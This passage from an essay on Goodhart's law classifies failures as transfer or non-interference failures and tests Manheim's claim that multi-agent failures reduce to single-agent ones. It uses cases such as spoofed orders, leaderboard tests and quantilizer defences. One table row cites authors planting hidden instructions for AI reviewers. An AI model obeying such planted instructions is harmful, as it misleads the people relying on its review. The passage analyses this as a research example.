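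Each kind of mistake can arise in three ways. The optimizer may have learned something false. It may have learned something true that stopped being true when the world changed, which Mateusz calls a *transfer failure*. Or its own action may have broken a relation that would otherwise have held, which he calls a *non-interference failure*.

Mateusz doesn't give other agents their own category. He describes adversarial Goodhart as "just a special case" of a transfer failure, in which the environment has changed between learning and acting. In discussing randomness, he also warns that an opponent may have chosen what looks like noise.

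The placement is doubtful for most of the seven cases. People in Hennessy and Goodhart's model fake *because* the statistician published a formula. If the suspected history is right, companies ran more private tests because readers relied on the ranks. In both cases the optimizer's own action disrupted the relation, which sounds more like a non-interference failure. The hold-fixed test is ambiguous in the same way, because its result can depend on whether we hold the others fixed before or after they react.

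This typology agrees with Manheim's definition about the self-interested laboratories. It counts a case as a Goodhart failure only if the optimizer, after learning the outcome, would see that it should have acted differently. A laboratory that correctly expected four rivals to bid 16 would bid 16 again, so its bid is not a Goodhart failure by this test.

### Three senses of "reduce"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "reduce", which can mean that two failures have the same statistical signature (the relation between M and G breaks down in the same way), that they have the same cause, or that the same remedy works for both.

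| Case | Does it have a single-optimizer signature? | Does it have a single-optimizer cause? | Can the failing party fix it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two booksellers' programs | Yes, extremal | No, the two rules fed each other | Yes, by fixing its own price |
| Grants, self-interested laboratories | No, the funder's metric still works | No | No, everyone has to bid less |
| Grants, laboratories that misjudge each other | Yes, a mistaken estimate | Yes | Yes, with better information |
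| Private leaderboard tests | Yes, mostly regressional | No, companies choose what to publish | Partly, by testing models on its own work |
| False orders | Yes, causal | No, a trader posts them to deceive | Only until he changes his pattern |
| Hidden instructions to AI reviewers | Yes, causal | No, authors plant them | Partly, until authors find another method |
| Rivals for one audience | Yes, causal | Probably, since no rival adapted | Only if customers can check the claims |
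| Colluding pricing programs | Yes, M stops tracking G | No, the sellers' strategies support each other | No, if the law covers only agreements |

Manheim's remark concerns the first two senses. He says that the failures have the signatures of single-agent failures but different causes. On that reading he is right about nearly every row. The exception is the self-interested laboratories, whose failure isn't a Goodhart failure, so coordination failure is the weakest item on his list. His remark doesn't imply that single-agent remedies are enough.

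Manheim's own paper gives a reason to doubt those remedies. One way to avoid over-optimizing is *satisficing*, or accepting a good-enough option instead of looking for the best. A more precise version, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the options. Manheim thinks such methods can prevent accidental over-optimization and keep an agent from exploiting others, but are "not effective as a defense against exploitative agents". He also expects them not to prevent systemic failures that arise from interaction.

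Suppose the wind-turbine firm has forecasts for 100 plots and buys one of the top ten at random instead of the top one. If a faulty instrument makes one forecast absurdly high, the chance of buying that plot falls from 100 to 10 per cent. If a landowner faked the forecast, the chance also falls to 10 per cent at first. But unlike a faulty instrument, the landowner can learn the new rule and fake ten forecasts, and the firm is then certain to buy one of his plots.

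Manheim's statement is a little too strong, because restraint protects against some exploiters. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, lowering the weight from 2 to 1 cuts the bias from 1 to 0.25, because people fake less when they gain less from it. Frankel and Kartik's advice to underuse the data relies on the same effect. The landowner might also give up if faking ten forecasts cost more than the sale would bring.

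How much restraint helps therefore depends on the cost of faking. Sarao's cost was close to zero because his software kept nearly all of his orders from trading. With c = 0.04 instead of 4, a weight of 2 would produce a bias of 100, and a trader would have to reduce the weight to 0.2 to return the bias to 1. At that weight, the trader would also be ignoring most of the real information in the order book. An exchange can raise c for every spoofer at once by making orders more expensive to cancel, which no trader can do alone.
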